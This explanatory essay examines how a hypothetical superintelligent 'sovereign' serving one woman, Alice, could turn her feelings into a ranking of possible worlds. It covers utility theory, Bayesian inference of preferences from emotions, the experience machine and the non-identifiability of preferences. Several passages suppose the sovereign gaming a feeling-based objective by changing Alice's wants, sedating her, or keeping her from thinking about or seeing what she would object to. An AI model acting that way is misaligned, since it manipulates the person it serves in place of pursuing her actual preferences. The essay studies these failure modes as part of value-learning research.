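# Working out which of a person's feelings to maximise, and how the errors add up

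## The problem of ranking worlds by a person's feelings

In decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to choose, a preference is a comparison in which a person prefers one thing to another or counts the two as equal. A utility function turns these comparisons into numbers, with higher numbers for the things she prefers. Some writers on artificial intelligence imagine a very capable machine that serves people by maximising such a function. But nobody has a ready-made set of these numbers for the machine to use. A person has feelings. She enjoys a meal, dreads an operation, or grieves when she learns of a death. The problem is how to get from feelings like these to a ranking of everything that could happen.

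According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists once agreed that people's decisions follow the pursuit of pleasure, so that preferring X to Y simply meant getting more pleasure from X. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should therefore ask only which of two things a person ranks higher. After that, preference became the starting point and utility a numerical summary of it. In the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the utility of an outcome is the extent to which a person wants it, whether or not it would please her. A mother who knowingly takes on hardship for her child's sake gives that outcome a high utility. Even a perfect measure of her pleasure would therefore not settle what she prefers.

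### Alice and the sovereign

Dorikka, a user of LessWrong (a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence), posed a simple version of the problem in *How do humans assign utilities to world states?* The post is dated 31 May 2015 on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the forum.

The machine in the post is a "sovereign", a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the book, explains that an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out one command and waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of aims that may lie far in the future. A genie's owner can see the result of one command before she gives another. A sovereign need not wait for her, so it needs a good account of her preferences before it starts. According to the same summary, the genie's pauses may not help much. A genie could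 describe its plan in advance, but the future is too big to describe in full, and a machine that is wrong about someone's values without knowing where would not know which details to point out.

Alice is the only human the sovereign serves. Dorikka calls her "a sack of meat that has certain emotions" in response to experiences and to conclusions about the world. Dorikka makes six assumptions to set aside related problems, and plans to drop them later, both individually and in combination.

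Both the sovereign and Alice have unlimited computing power, so no method fails merely because the sovereign would need too much time or too many simulations to use it. Alice also makes no mistakes in reasoning and always works out what follows from the facts she knows. An ordinary person may not, and so may dread a medical test that she already knows enough to recognise as harmless.

The sovereign serves Alice alone. This sets aside the question of how to combine different people's preferences, which Dorikka regards as a separate hard problem. Other people still count to the extent that Alice cares about them, so it matters that she can also read minds and knows the preferences of every other sentient being. Otherwise she might want her brother to get his wish but be mistaken about what it is.

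Dorikka assumes that Alice's preferences, including how she weighs the present against the future, never change, whatever she lives through or learns. Otherwise, the sovereign would have to choose between serving Alice as she is now and Alice as she will be in twenty years. It might also be easier for the sovereign to change what she wants than to provide it. Dorikka summarises the assumption as "no spread, no distance", two terms from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes that a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Spread is the uncertainty or randomness in a prediction of what someone would want. Distance is the gap between that idealised wish and anything they would recognise as their own today. Dorikka's assumptions do not rule out Yudkowsky's third term, muddle, which means wants that contradict one another,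 so Alice's fixed preferences may still be inconsistent.

The remaining assumption is that Alice and the sovereign can both deduce the whole future from the present, given what the sovereign does. Dorikka pictures a single history of the universe up to now, from which different worldlines (complete histories of the world) branch. The sovereign's action determines which worldline comes about, and Alice can state any detail of any of them. The sovereign therefore faces no uncertainty and effectively chooses a worldline when it chooses an action.

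The machine then has complete information about every possible future, including what Alice would feel in it or about it, but it still has to work out which future she prefers.

### Preference orderings and utility functions

In world A, Alice moves back to the coast where she grew up. In world B, she stays in her current city, and in world C, she takes a job abroad. A preference ordering over these worlds must be complete, so for any two of them, Alice either prefers one or counts them as equal. It must also be transitive, meaning that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C. When both conditions hold, the worlds form a single ranking from best to worst, with ties allowed.

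Either condition can fail. Sometimes a person has no preference between two things because she lacks a fact or has not thought about the choice, and the assumptions about Alice rule out that case. Other gaps in her preferences look harder to close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the death of a friend or the deaths of two acquaintances, because she cannot weigh the two losses on a common scale. More computing power seems unlikely to help her.

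The clearest failure of transitivity is a circle, in which Alice prefers world A to B, B to C, and C to A. She then prefers some other world to whichever one the sovereign picks. Philosophers often use the "money pump" to argue that such preferences are irrational. In this argument, a stamp collector has circular preferences among three stamps and will pay ten cents for each swap to one she likes better. After three swaps she has her original stamp back and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. Critics have questioned the assumption that she would pay something for every swap, however many she had already made.

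Ranking worlds by a person's feelings can also fail because some differences are too small to feel. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. A drinker who dislikes sweet coffee cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she counts them as equal. If each cup's being equal to the next made them all equal, she would have to count the first cup as equal to the last, which she clearly does not. A sovereign that ranked worlds by the strength of Alice's feelings could have the same problem when worlds differed too little for her to feel the difference. Alice would know how many grains were in every cup, but that knowledge need not change how she felt about them.

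The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state that a utility function can represent any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of worlds. The function gives each world a number U so that U(A) is greater than U(B) exactly when Alice prefers A to B. If Alice prefers A to B and B to C, the function could assign them 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1, because only the order of the numbers matters.

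In this basic form the function is only a convenience. For a thousand worlds, it replaces 499,500 pairwise comparisons with a thousand numbers. Learning how much more Alice prefers one world to another takes further evidence, usually her attitude to lotteries. If U(A) is 1 and U(C) is 0, and she is indifferent between B for certain and a ticket with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of C, then U(B) is 0.75. The sovereign knows every outcome in advance and never faces a lottery, so the order alone would be enough for it to pick the best worldline. But it has to build that order from many separate feelings, and combining them depends on how much each one favours one world over another.

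### Signs and weights

Dorikka finds two difficulties that remain even with all the assumptions in place. First, the sovereign sees that Alice has different feelings in response to different things, and it must determine which to maximise and which to minimise. Second, it then has a separate scale for each feeling, and must determine how much of one feeling is worth giving up for more of another. Dorikka asks what the state of the art is on both problems, and how confident anyone can be that the answers are satisfactory.

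The post contains no formula, but a weighted sum shows how the two difficulties fit together:

U(world) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ = Σ wᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is the amount of feeling i that a world produces in Alice, and wᵢ is the weight of that feeling in her ranking. The first difficulty is working out the sign of each weight, which is positive if more of the feeling counts in favour of a world and negative if more of it counts against. The second is working out the size of each weight.

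The table uses invented figures for the three worlds and includes only two feelings, calm and nostalgia. Calm always has a weight of +1, and the last three columns give U for three different weights on nostalgia.

| World | Calm | Nostalgia | U, nostalgia at −1 | U, nostalgia at +1 | U, nostalgia at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the coast) | 5 | 6 | −1 | 11 | 17 |
| B (the city) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
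| C (abroad) | 2 | 8 | −6 | 10 | 18 |

A different world comes first in each column, though Alice's feelings are the same in all of them. If the true weight on nostalgia is +1, she likes A best and B least. A sovereign that sets the weight at +2 has the right sign but the wrong size, and it chooses C, her second choice. One that sets it at −1 has the wrong sign and chooses B, the world she ranks last. A mistake about size can do as much damage in other cases, but a mistake about sign has a further problem. All else being equal, it makes the sovereign work to bring about what Alice wants less of, and a more capable sovereign will bring about more of it.

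Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so the sovereign needs only the ratios between the sizes of the weights, along with the sign of each one. With twenty kinds of feeling, there are 2²⁰ ways to assign the signs alone, a little over a million.

The linear form is a fairly drastic simplification. It values each additional unit of a feeling the same, so the tenth hour of calm is worth as much as the first. It also requires preference independence, which means that the value of more of one feeling must not depend on how much of the others Alice has. Fear mixed with exhilaration on a fairground ride may well make her afternoon better, while the same amount of fear in a hospital corridor makes it worse, and no single w for fear can express both. The sum also leaves out anything Alice cares about that doesn't affect her feelings.

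Some preferences cannot be represented by the formula, whatever the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* describes a lexicographic preference, which gives one good absolute priority over another, just as alphabetical order puts a word's first letter before its second. Suppose Alice ranks freedom from terror above amusement, so that no amount of amusement makes up for any increase in terror. If terror has the weight −w₁ and amusement the weight w₂, both w₁ and w₂ are positive. World X has less terror than world Y by an amount e, and less amusement by an amount d. Alice prefers X, but the sum ranks Y higher whenever w₁e is smaller than w₂d. If terror can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, then for any choice of weights the sum will rank some pair of worlds wrongly. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that with two continuously varying goods, no ordinary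 utility function, weighted sum or otherwise, can represent such a preference.

Ranking the worlds separately by each feeling, without using the amounts, has its own problem. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause showed in 1986, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no rule for merging such rankings into an overall one meets four plausible-looking conditions and also yields a complete and transitive result. The theorem belongs to the same family as the impossibility results about combining many people's votes. Dorikka restricted the problem to one person to avoid combining preferences, but combining one person's feelings raises a version of the same problem.

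Dorikka mentions two possible fixes for the problem of choosing which feelings to maximise. The sovereign could train on an existing data set, or it could simulate other humans, give them access to Alice's feelings and thoughts, and have them discuss each feeling and decide as a committee. Dorikka thinks most such methods carry some chance of error, which builds up each time the sovereign has to use them. The main complaint is that both fixes "bootstrap off" an assumed human ability to tell which feelings to maximise, and add only computing power.

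## What an emotional reaction reveals about a preference

Many psychologists hold that a feeling comes from a person's appraisal of an event. In these appraisal theories, as Ong, Zaki and Goodman explain in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (2018), a person judges the event by features that matter to her, such as whether it helps or hinders her goals. Two people who want different things can therefore feel differently about the same event. Their earlier beliefs also matter. A 3% pay rise pleases an employee who expected nothing and disappoints one who expected 10%, even if both want money equally.

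Ordinary people seem to reason about emotions in this way. Ong and colleagues showed participants a person playing a gamble, varied the payoffs and the odds, and asked how the player would feel. The answers depended on the amount won and on how far it was above or below the gamble's average payoff. Participants expected players to react more strongly to a below-average payoff than to an above-average one, and to feel worse after narrowly missing a bigger prize.

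If Alice could foresee everything, she would never be surprised and would rarely feel relief or disappointment. Dorikka planned to drop the assumptions about Alice later, and to study her reactions we first have to drop the assumption that she knows the future. Alice now learns about events as they happen, and she may be mistaken about them.

### Alice misses a promotion

Alice applies for a promotion, learns she did not get it, and feels relief. Perhaps she disliked the job and applied only because her manager pressed her to. Perhaps she wanted the job but was afraid of failing at it. Or perhaps she wanted a rival to have it, because he has three children and needs the money more.

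The sovereign should respond differently in each case. If Alice disliked the job, it should keep her out of similar ones. If she feared failing, it might offer her the same job with a year of training. If she wanted her rival to have the post, it should help him get it. In that last case, her relief would be misplaced if the company had hired someone other than him.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the sovereign can learn from the relief:

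P(preference | relief) ∝ P(relief | preference) × P(preference)

After the sovereign sees Alice's relief, the probability of each explanation is proportional to its earlier probability times the chance that she would feel relief if that explanation were true. The table uses invented numbers and includes a fourth possibility, that she simply wanted the job.

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of relief | Product | Probability afterwards |
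|---|---|---|---|---|
| She simply wanted the job | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.5% |
| She disliked the job | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 40% |
| She feared failing at it | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 35% |
| She wanted her rival to have it | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 22.5% |

Alice's relief almost rules out the explanation that seemed most likely at the start. It distinguishes much less between the other three, because she would probably feel relief under any of them. Their ranking afterwards depends mostly on what the sovereign believed beforehand. If it had initially assigned 0.10 to dislike of the job and 0.20 to the rival, the rival would have been the most likely explanation afterwards, at 44%.

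To settle the matter, the sovereign needs a case in which the explanations predict different feelings. It can work out how Alice would react if the post went to a stranger, or if the job came with so much help that she could not fail. If her relief disappears in the first case, she probably cared about her rival, and if it disappears in the second, she was probably afraid of failing.

It would also help to know what the relief is about. Ong and colleagues point out that "John is angry" doesn't distinguish anger at a bad result from anger at the unfair process that led to it. They wrote in 2018 that the Bayesian models then in use could not represent what an emotion is about in this way, and that finding a good representation of emotions might be the field's largest obstacle.

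### Reasoning backwards from feelings

Psychologists call this kind of inference reverse appraisal. Alice's beliefs are usually as uncertain as her desires, so the general formula works out both together:

P(b, d | e, o) ∝ P(e | b, d, o) × P(b, d)

Here b stands for her beliefs, d for her desires, e for her emotion and o for the outcome. An observer who sees only her face has a further step, because a smile can accompany more than one emotion. For an expression x, the observer adds up over all the emotions that might lie behind it:

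P(b, d | x, o) ∝ P(b, d) × Σₑ P(x | e) P(e | b, d, o)

People make errors when they infer feelings from expressions. Intense joy and intense distress can produce similar faces, and Ong and colleagues report systematic differences between cultures in how people read expressions. The sovereign sees Alice's feelings directly, so it can use the simpler formula.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues, described in the same review, shows why beliefs and desires have to be worked out together. Participants read about a woman who puts white powder in a colleague's coffee. The colleague lives or dies, and the woman shows an emotion such as surprise. Participants then judged whether she had thought the powder was sugar or poison, and whether she had wanted to harm her colleague. If the colleague dies and the woman looks surprised, she may well have thought the powder was sugar. But her surprise when the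 colleague survives suggests she expected poison to work. A Bayesian model of this kind closely matched the participants' judgements.

In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) studied a richer case, the "Split or Steal" round of the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Splitting never earns a player more money than stealing, yet contestants split about half the time, so they seem to want something besides money.

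From a player's single choice, the model estimates six preference weights and how likely she thought the other player was to split. Three of the weights measure how much she cares about money, about not ending up with more than the other player, and about not ending up with less. The other three measure how much she wants people to think well of her on each of these points. The model then compares the result with what she wanted, what she expected, and what she would have got if either player had chosen differently. It uses these comparisons to predict how strongly she feels each of 20 emotions, including envy, guilt, relief and joy.

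To learn that last conversion, the researchers asked 554 people online to predict players' emotions. Each person saw eight games, with a photograph of the player, both players' choices and a pot of between $2 and $207,365. They then tested the model on predictions that another 1,512 people made about 20 players, each of whom had a short description, such as a software engineer or a city council member. They measured agreement with a coefficient on which 1 is a perfect match.

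| Version of the model | Agreement on emotions overall | Agreement on how particular players differ |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Without inferring preferences from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| With money as the only thing players want | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The right-hand column is probably more useful for Alice's case, since the sovereign serves a particular person. Most of a reaction is predictable from the event, because nearly everyone would rather win than lose. The differences between people depend on what each of them wants, and the two reduced models mostly failed to capture these differences. Observers expected the engineer to feel more envy than the council member after both had split and lost everything, because they thought the engineer cared more about not ending up worse off. They knew little about either person beyond a photograph and a job title,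 so some of this was stereotype.

The results for joy show that a single feeling can reflect several preferences at once. Observers predicted about as much joy for a player who split the pot and took half as for one who stole and took all of it. Someone who used joy to estimate winnings would wrongly conclude that the two players had won about the same amount.

Houlihan and colleagues modelled how observers reason about contestants' emotions, and did not test whether the contestants felt what the observers predicted. They cite an earlier result on real feelings, in which a program used people's appraisals of an event (ratings of 25 features, such as how expected it was) to choose which of 14 emotions the person had reported. It was right for 51% of 6,000 real-life events, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Appraisals therefore carry a lot of information about emotions, but the program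 still got about half of them wrong.

Terada, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, reasoned in the direction the sovereign needs, from choices and emotions to preferences. Their model has one unknown, an angle θ that describes how a person weighs her own payoff against someone else's:

U = cos θ × (own payoff) + sin θ × (other's payoff)

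At 0° she cares only about her own payoff, and at 45° she weighs her own and the other player's payoffs equally. The researchers applied the model to data from 711 people who had each played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to exploit the other. The counterpart showed a facial expression after each round.

In the model, joy after mutual cooperation suggests an angle near 45°, while regret suggests one near 0°, because a selfish player has missed a chance to take more. These interpretations reverse after the counterpart exploits the participant, when joy suggests selfishness. Anger at being exploited is almost no help in estimating the angle, since both selfish and generous people feel it.

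In one game, the participant heard at the start that the counterpart had a bad reputation, so the model's estimate began at 0°. Two rounds of cooperation and joy moved it towards equal weighting. Anger in the third round moved it part of the way back, and regret after a defection in the fourth reversed that shift. By round 20 the estimate was 41°.

Across all participants, the model's angles correlated at 0.36 with participants' final ratings of the counterpart's reputation. Terada and colleagues regard this as close alignment, but it accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings. The experiment also tested only whether people draw conclusions similar to the model's. It could not test whether those conclusions were right, because the researchers had scripted the counterpart's expressions and there was no real person behind them.

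*Disentangling Social and Material Preferences from Emotional Expressions* compared inferences about what a person wants with inferences about how she weighs other people. It used an ultimatum game in which one player proposes how to divide several issues and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The 323 participants watched agents react with stronger or weaker emotions to different allocations, then estimated which outcomes each agent valued and how it weighed itself against others.

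Participants could work out what an agent wanted only to the extent that its reactions distinguished the possibilities. If every offer that gives Alice more theatre tickets also gives her more cash, an observer cannot tell from her smile which she wanted. Her reaction to an offer with more tickets and less cash could help separate the two. Participants' estimates of how much weight agents gave to others corresponded only weakly to the predictions of a Bayesian model and clustered near the centre of the scale. Participants may have assumed from the start that most people are moderately selfish, or the scale may have measured their views badly, and the study rules out neither explanation. If participants did hold such a strong assumption, they would see an egoist and an altruist as much more alike than they are, even after watching both react.

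### Feelings as the target and feelings as evidence

In these experiments, a feeling is a clue to what someone wants. Using feelings this way can lead to very different actions from maximising the weighted sum U = Σ wᵢfᵢ, in which feelings are the quantities to increase or reduce.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of valuing not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had occasion to show it. Suppose Alice feels dread when she imagines one in hers. A sovereign that treats her dread as evidence of her preference keeps scorpions out, but one that tries to minimise the dread could do equally well by making sure she never thinks about scorpions.

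De Font-Reaulx argues that people value many things for the sake of others, and that a machine can use these connections to predict values it has never observed. He writes the value V of an outcome o as its value in itself, r(o), plus what it contributes to other outcomes that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Suppose Alice is considering a flu vaccination. It would reduce her chance of flu from 30% to 10%, and she values flu at −50 and staying well at 0. The impact is (−50 × 0.1) − (−50 × 0.3), which is +10. If the sore arm counts for −2, the vaccination has a value of +8. Her discomfort at the needle is genuine, but a sovereign that read it as a preference against vaccination would get the sign wrong.

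Flu feels bad too, so feelings alone could still explain the example, with a large unpleasant one outweighing a small one. A harder test would use an outcome that matters to Alice even when she feels nothing about it.

In the first of four hypothetical worlds, Alice's friend lives. In the second, the friend dies and Alice grieves. In the third, the friend dies abroad and Alice never learns of it, because letters keep arriving in the friend's handwriting. In the fourth, the friend dies and Alice knows it, but a drug removes her grief. The scores are invented, with contentment weighted +1 and grief −1.

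| World | Contentment | Grief | Score from feelings | Rank by feelings | Rank on surveying all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend lives | 8 | 0 | 8 | Joint 1st | 1st |
| The friend dies and Alice grieves | 3 | 7 | −4 | 4th | 2nd |
| The friend dies and Alice never learns of it | 8 | 0 | 8 | Joint 1st | 4th |
| The friend dies and a drug removes the grief | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3rd | 3rd |

The last column shows how Alice might rank the worlds if she read a full description of each before any of them came about. She wants her friend to live. If the friend has to die, she would rather know and mourn than take the drug, and she minds the forged letters most. Someone else might well prefer the drug. The argument depends only on Alice ranking the world in which her friend lives above the one in which she never learns of the death.

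No choice of weights can produce that preference. Alice feels exactly the same in the two worlds, so every fᵢ is the same, and the sum comes out the same whatever the weights are. If the friend is sometimes tiresome, and the letters are not, the forged letters even come out ahead. To separate the two worlds, the sovereign needs a term for the fact itself:

U(world) = Σ wᵢfᵢ + Σ vⱼgⱼ

Here each gⱼ is a fact about the world, such as whether Alice's friend is alive, and vⱼ is how much Alice cares about it. Her feelings can help the sovereign estimate vⱼ. Grief at the news of her friend's death is good evidence that she wanted her friend alive, and removing the grief does not make that preference go away.

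The example relaxes Dorikka's assumption that Alice knows everything. If she did, she would learn of the death at once and the letters could not deceive her. The assumption hides part of the problem, because someone who knows every fact can have some feeling about every fact that matters to her. Part of the problem remains even under the assumption, since the drug would work on someone who knew everything. Alice may be ignorant while she lives in a world, but she must know what it contains when she ranks it.

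She will also have feelings when she surveys the four worlds, probably including horror at the forged letters. A sovereign could use that horror as evidence of what she prefers. But if it treated the horror as a feeling to minimise, it could sedate her before she read the descriptions, or never show them to her. Considering her feelings about a world instead of her feelings inside it does not help unless the sovereign also stops treating her feelings as the thing to optimise.

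A hedonist, who thinks that only experience makes a life go well, can accept that Alice prefers her friend to live and still say that the deception does her no harm. That claim is about what is good for Alice, but the sovereign has to find out what she prefers, and people can prefer things that don't affect their own well-being.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick described the best-known case of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone could float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, convinced she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Others could plug in too, so nobody would need her outside. Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse. He argued that they want to do certain things, not only to experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person,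 and someone floating in a tank is not brave or kind.

People might refuse the machine only because they are reluctant to give up a familiar life. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave. When told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, nearly nine in ten chose to stay. When told nothing about their real life, a little under half stayed. When told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, they split about evenly. If people valued contact with reality above everything else, most should have chosen to leave in all three cases.

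Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), found that more than four in five people turned down something close to Nozick's original offer. Some of their reasons, such as a worry that the machine might break down, had nothing to do with a preference for reality. He then asked about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had to choose permanently between the machine and reality. This kept respondents' attachment to their own familiar lives out of the choice. Slightly more than half thought the machine was the better choice for him.

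These were small surveys about imaginary choices, and people may not have fully believed in a machine that never failed. The results weaken the argument that refusals of Nozick's offer show how much people value reality. But they give little support to the view that only feelings matter. Hardly anyone chose a real life in prison, but roughly half the respondents to the other revised versions still chose reality, with no promise that it would feel better.

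People seem to differ, so the sovereign has to find out which kind of person Alice is. Her feelings inside the machine would not help, because the machine would give her experiences she liked whichever kind she was. Her feelings about the prospect of entering it might help, if the sovereign could tell an objection to unreality from a fear of change.

### Separating preferences from irrationality

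The sovereign could ignore feelings and watch what Alice does instead. If she always takes the coast road, she presumably likes the coast. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a machine infers what someone values from her behaviour in this way. But people make mistakes. Alice may take the coast road out of habit, even though she would enjoy another road more.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour is not enough to separate what she wants from how poorly she pursues it. They model a person as two parts. A reward function R says how much she values each action in each situation. A planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all her good sense, biases and mistakes. Her policy π lists what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. They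 assume that the machine already knows π perfectly, so more observation cannot help, and neither can the sovereign's unlimited computing power.

The machine has to split π into a planner and a reward function. Any reward function at all will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. Suppose that Alice walks past an ice-cream shop every afternoon without going in. At least three extreme accounts explain it:

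- She does not want ice cream, and she always does what she most wants at that moment.
- She wants ice cream, and she always does whatever serves her wishes worst.
- She wants nothing at all, and simply follows a fixed routine.

The account in which Alice acts against her wishes is one case of a general construction. For any planner p, define its opposite −p as the planner that treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. So if one account of Alice fits her behaviour, the account that reverses both her values and how she pursues them fits it too. A sovereign that chose the reversed account would get the sign of every weight in the sum wrong.

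Choosing wrongly could do great harm. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy a machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Alice's behaviour is compatible with every reward function, including that one.

The paper's main result is that Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest account, does not work here. Scientists routinely use the principle because infinitely many theories fit any set of data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing the signs twice takes only a short piece of extra code, so the reversed account is about as simple as the true one. The three extreme accounts are close to the simplest possible,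 because a short program can construct each directly from π.

The account most people would consider reasonable is probably much longer. For example, Alice may love ice cream but be trying to eat less sugar, and give in when she is tired. A full account would have to include the exact strength of each of these tendencies. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of those people's preferences has to include that difference. A reasonable account also depends on judgements that vary between people. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some participants in another study changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument.

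The proof has limits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the reasonable account was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations such as reversing a sign are short, which seems fair. They conjecture that the reasonable account is long, and argue for this but don't prove it. They point out that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions, which they did not get from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

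Adding Alice's feelings to the evidence does not remove the need for such assumptions. Suppose that a function q turns what she wants, R, and what happens, o, into a feeling. Its opposite, −q, is defined in the same way, so that −q(R, o) = q(−R, o). The account with −p, −q and −R then fits everything she does and feels. It describes a woman who always acts against her wishes and is delighted when she doesn't get what she wants. Nobody would believe this account, but her feelings alone cannot rule it out. Even if the sovereign can see that delight is pleasant, it still has to assume that people are usually pleased to get what they want.

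Once the sovereign makes that assumption, it can learn a great deal from feelings. De Font-Reaulx describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label, and his behaviour is the same either way. If he is disappointed when he opens the can, he probably wanted tuna, and the sovereign learns about both his preference and his mistake. Similarly, if Alice finally buys an ice cream and regrets it for the rest of the day, that is evidence that she gave in to temptation.

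The models of emotion rely on similar assumptions. Terada and colleagues build theirs into the equations, where joy increases with how well the outcome suits the person's preferences. Houlihan and colleagues' model learns the connection between preferences and emotions from observers, so its assumptions are those of the observers.

The assumption is a reasonable default, but it fails when Alice does not know that her wish has not come true, as with the forged letters, and when a drug has removed the feeling. It can also mislead when her beliefs are false. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a smoker who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it has little effect on his health. His pleasure and behaviour both suggest that he wants to smoke, but neither shows that he would stop if he knew the facts. People also sometimes get what they wanted and don't enjoy it, or enjoy something they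 wish they didn't, because liking, wanting and approving don't always go together.

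## Deciding which feelings to increase and which to reduce

Alice can like, want or approve of a feeling without doing all three, so the sovereign cannot assume that she wants more of a feeling because it is pleasant. It needs a rule for giving each feeling a sign, positive if the feeling should be increased and negative if it should be reduced. Four rules seem natural. The sovereign could increase the feelings that are pleasant, the ones Alice seeks out, the ones she endorses having, or the ones that fit their occasion, and reduce the rest.

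These five feelings can serve as a test:

- Alice grieves for a friend who has died. She keeps away from the places they used to go together, but she thinks it is right to grieve.
- She is angry that a landlord has cheated her neighbour. She keeps reading about the case, and thinks anyone decent would be angry.
- She craves a drug that she stopped enjoying years ago. She still takes it, and wishes she didn't crave it.
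- She enjoys sad music, plays it most evenings and sees nothing wrong with that.
- She is proud of her grandfather for rescuing three children from a fire, and she loves telling the story. In fact another man rescued them, so this case drops the assumption that Alice knows everything.

| Feeling | Is it pleasant? | Does she seek it out? | Does she endorse it? | Does it fit its occasion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
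| Grief for a friend | Reduce | Reduce | Increase | Increase |
| Anger at an injustice | Reduce | Increase | Increase | Increase |
| Drug craving | Reduce | Increase | Reduce | Reduce |
| Enjoyment of sad music | Increase | Increase | Increase | No clear answer |
| Pride in a false belief | Increase | Increase | Increase | Reduce |

No feeling in the table gets the same result under all four rules. Endorsement and fit give the most similar results, differing clearly only on the pride. Small details can also change a result. For example, if Alice visited her friend's grave every week, then under the second rule, the sovereign should increase her grief.

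### Whether the feeling is pleasant

Under the first rule, the sovereign observes the valence of each feeling and uses it as the sign. *What are Emotions?*, a post on GreaterWrong, supports this by arguing that whoever has an emotion automatically values it, positively or negatively. Nobody had to train people to dislike pain, and it sounds odd to ask someone why she wants to be happy, though it makes sense to ask why she wants money. According to the post, pain still hurts people who seem to welcome it, such as keen weightlifters, but they accept it to get something they want more.

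The rule also works reasonably well on average. According to the textbook chapter *Emotion Experience and Well-Being*, people who have pleasant emotions more often and unpleasant ones less often tend to be more satisfied with their lives.

Grief is a harder case than a weightlifter's pain. The weightlifter puts up with pain to get stronger, but Alice's grief gains her nothing and cannot bring her friend back. If she would still refuse a drug that removed it, she seems to object to losing the grief itself.

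The rule may also put the plus or minus sign on the wrong thing. Patrick Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, starts from the idea that pleasant and unpleasant experiences represent things as good or bad, and asks which things they represent this way. If Alice's grief represents her friend's death as bad, its unpleasantness is a reason to count the death against a world, but it doesn't settle whether the grief itself counts for or against that world.

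In a reply to *What are Emotions?*, a commenter suggests that people care about their feelings as well as the things the feelings are about. Suppose a surgeon offers to make you unable to feel happy about something you want, even when you know you have it. The surgeon will also add an urge to pursue it, so that you stay motivated. The commenter expects most people to refuse, because they want both the thing and the happiness. If that is right, the sovereign still has to work out whether to increase or reduce each feeling, but it cannot do so from valence alone.

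### Whether she seeks it out

Under the second rule, the sovereign watches what Alice does and increases the feelings she acts to get. This works well for sad music, because she chooses to play it over other things. But for many other feelings, there is little behaviour to observe. Alice did nothing to bring on her grief, and she may go to a film for the story rather than for any particular feeling.

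The rule does worst with the craving. Alice seeks the drug, which relieves the craving for a while. But a machine that learns only from her behaviour observes her returning to the whole cycle repeatedly, and it cannot determine which part attracts her.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, quotes his description of liking as close to how palatable a food is and wanting as close to appetite or craving. Some interventions suppress wanting without affecting liking, and others do the reverse.

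In one experiment that Sotala describes, Tindell, Berridge and colleagues studied how rats respond to very salty water. Rats normally dislike the taste and avoid it. When the researchers deprived them of salt, the rats began both to want the salty water and to like it. They wanted it before they had tasted it in their deprived state, so they could not have learned from experience that they would now enjoy it. A rat cannot describe its pleasure, so researchers have to infer both wanting and liking from its behaviour.

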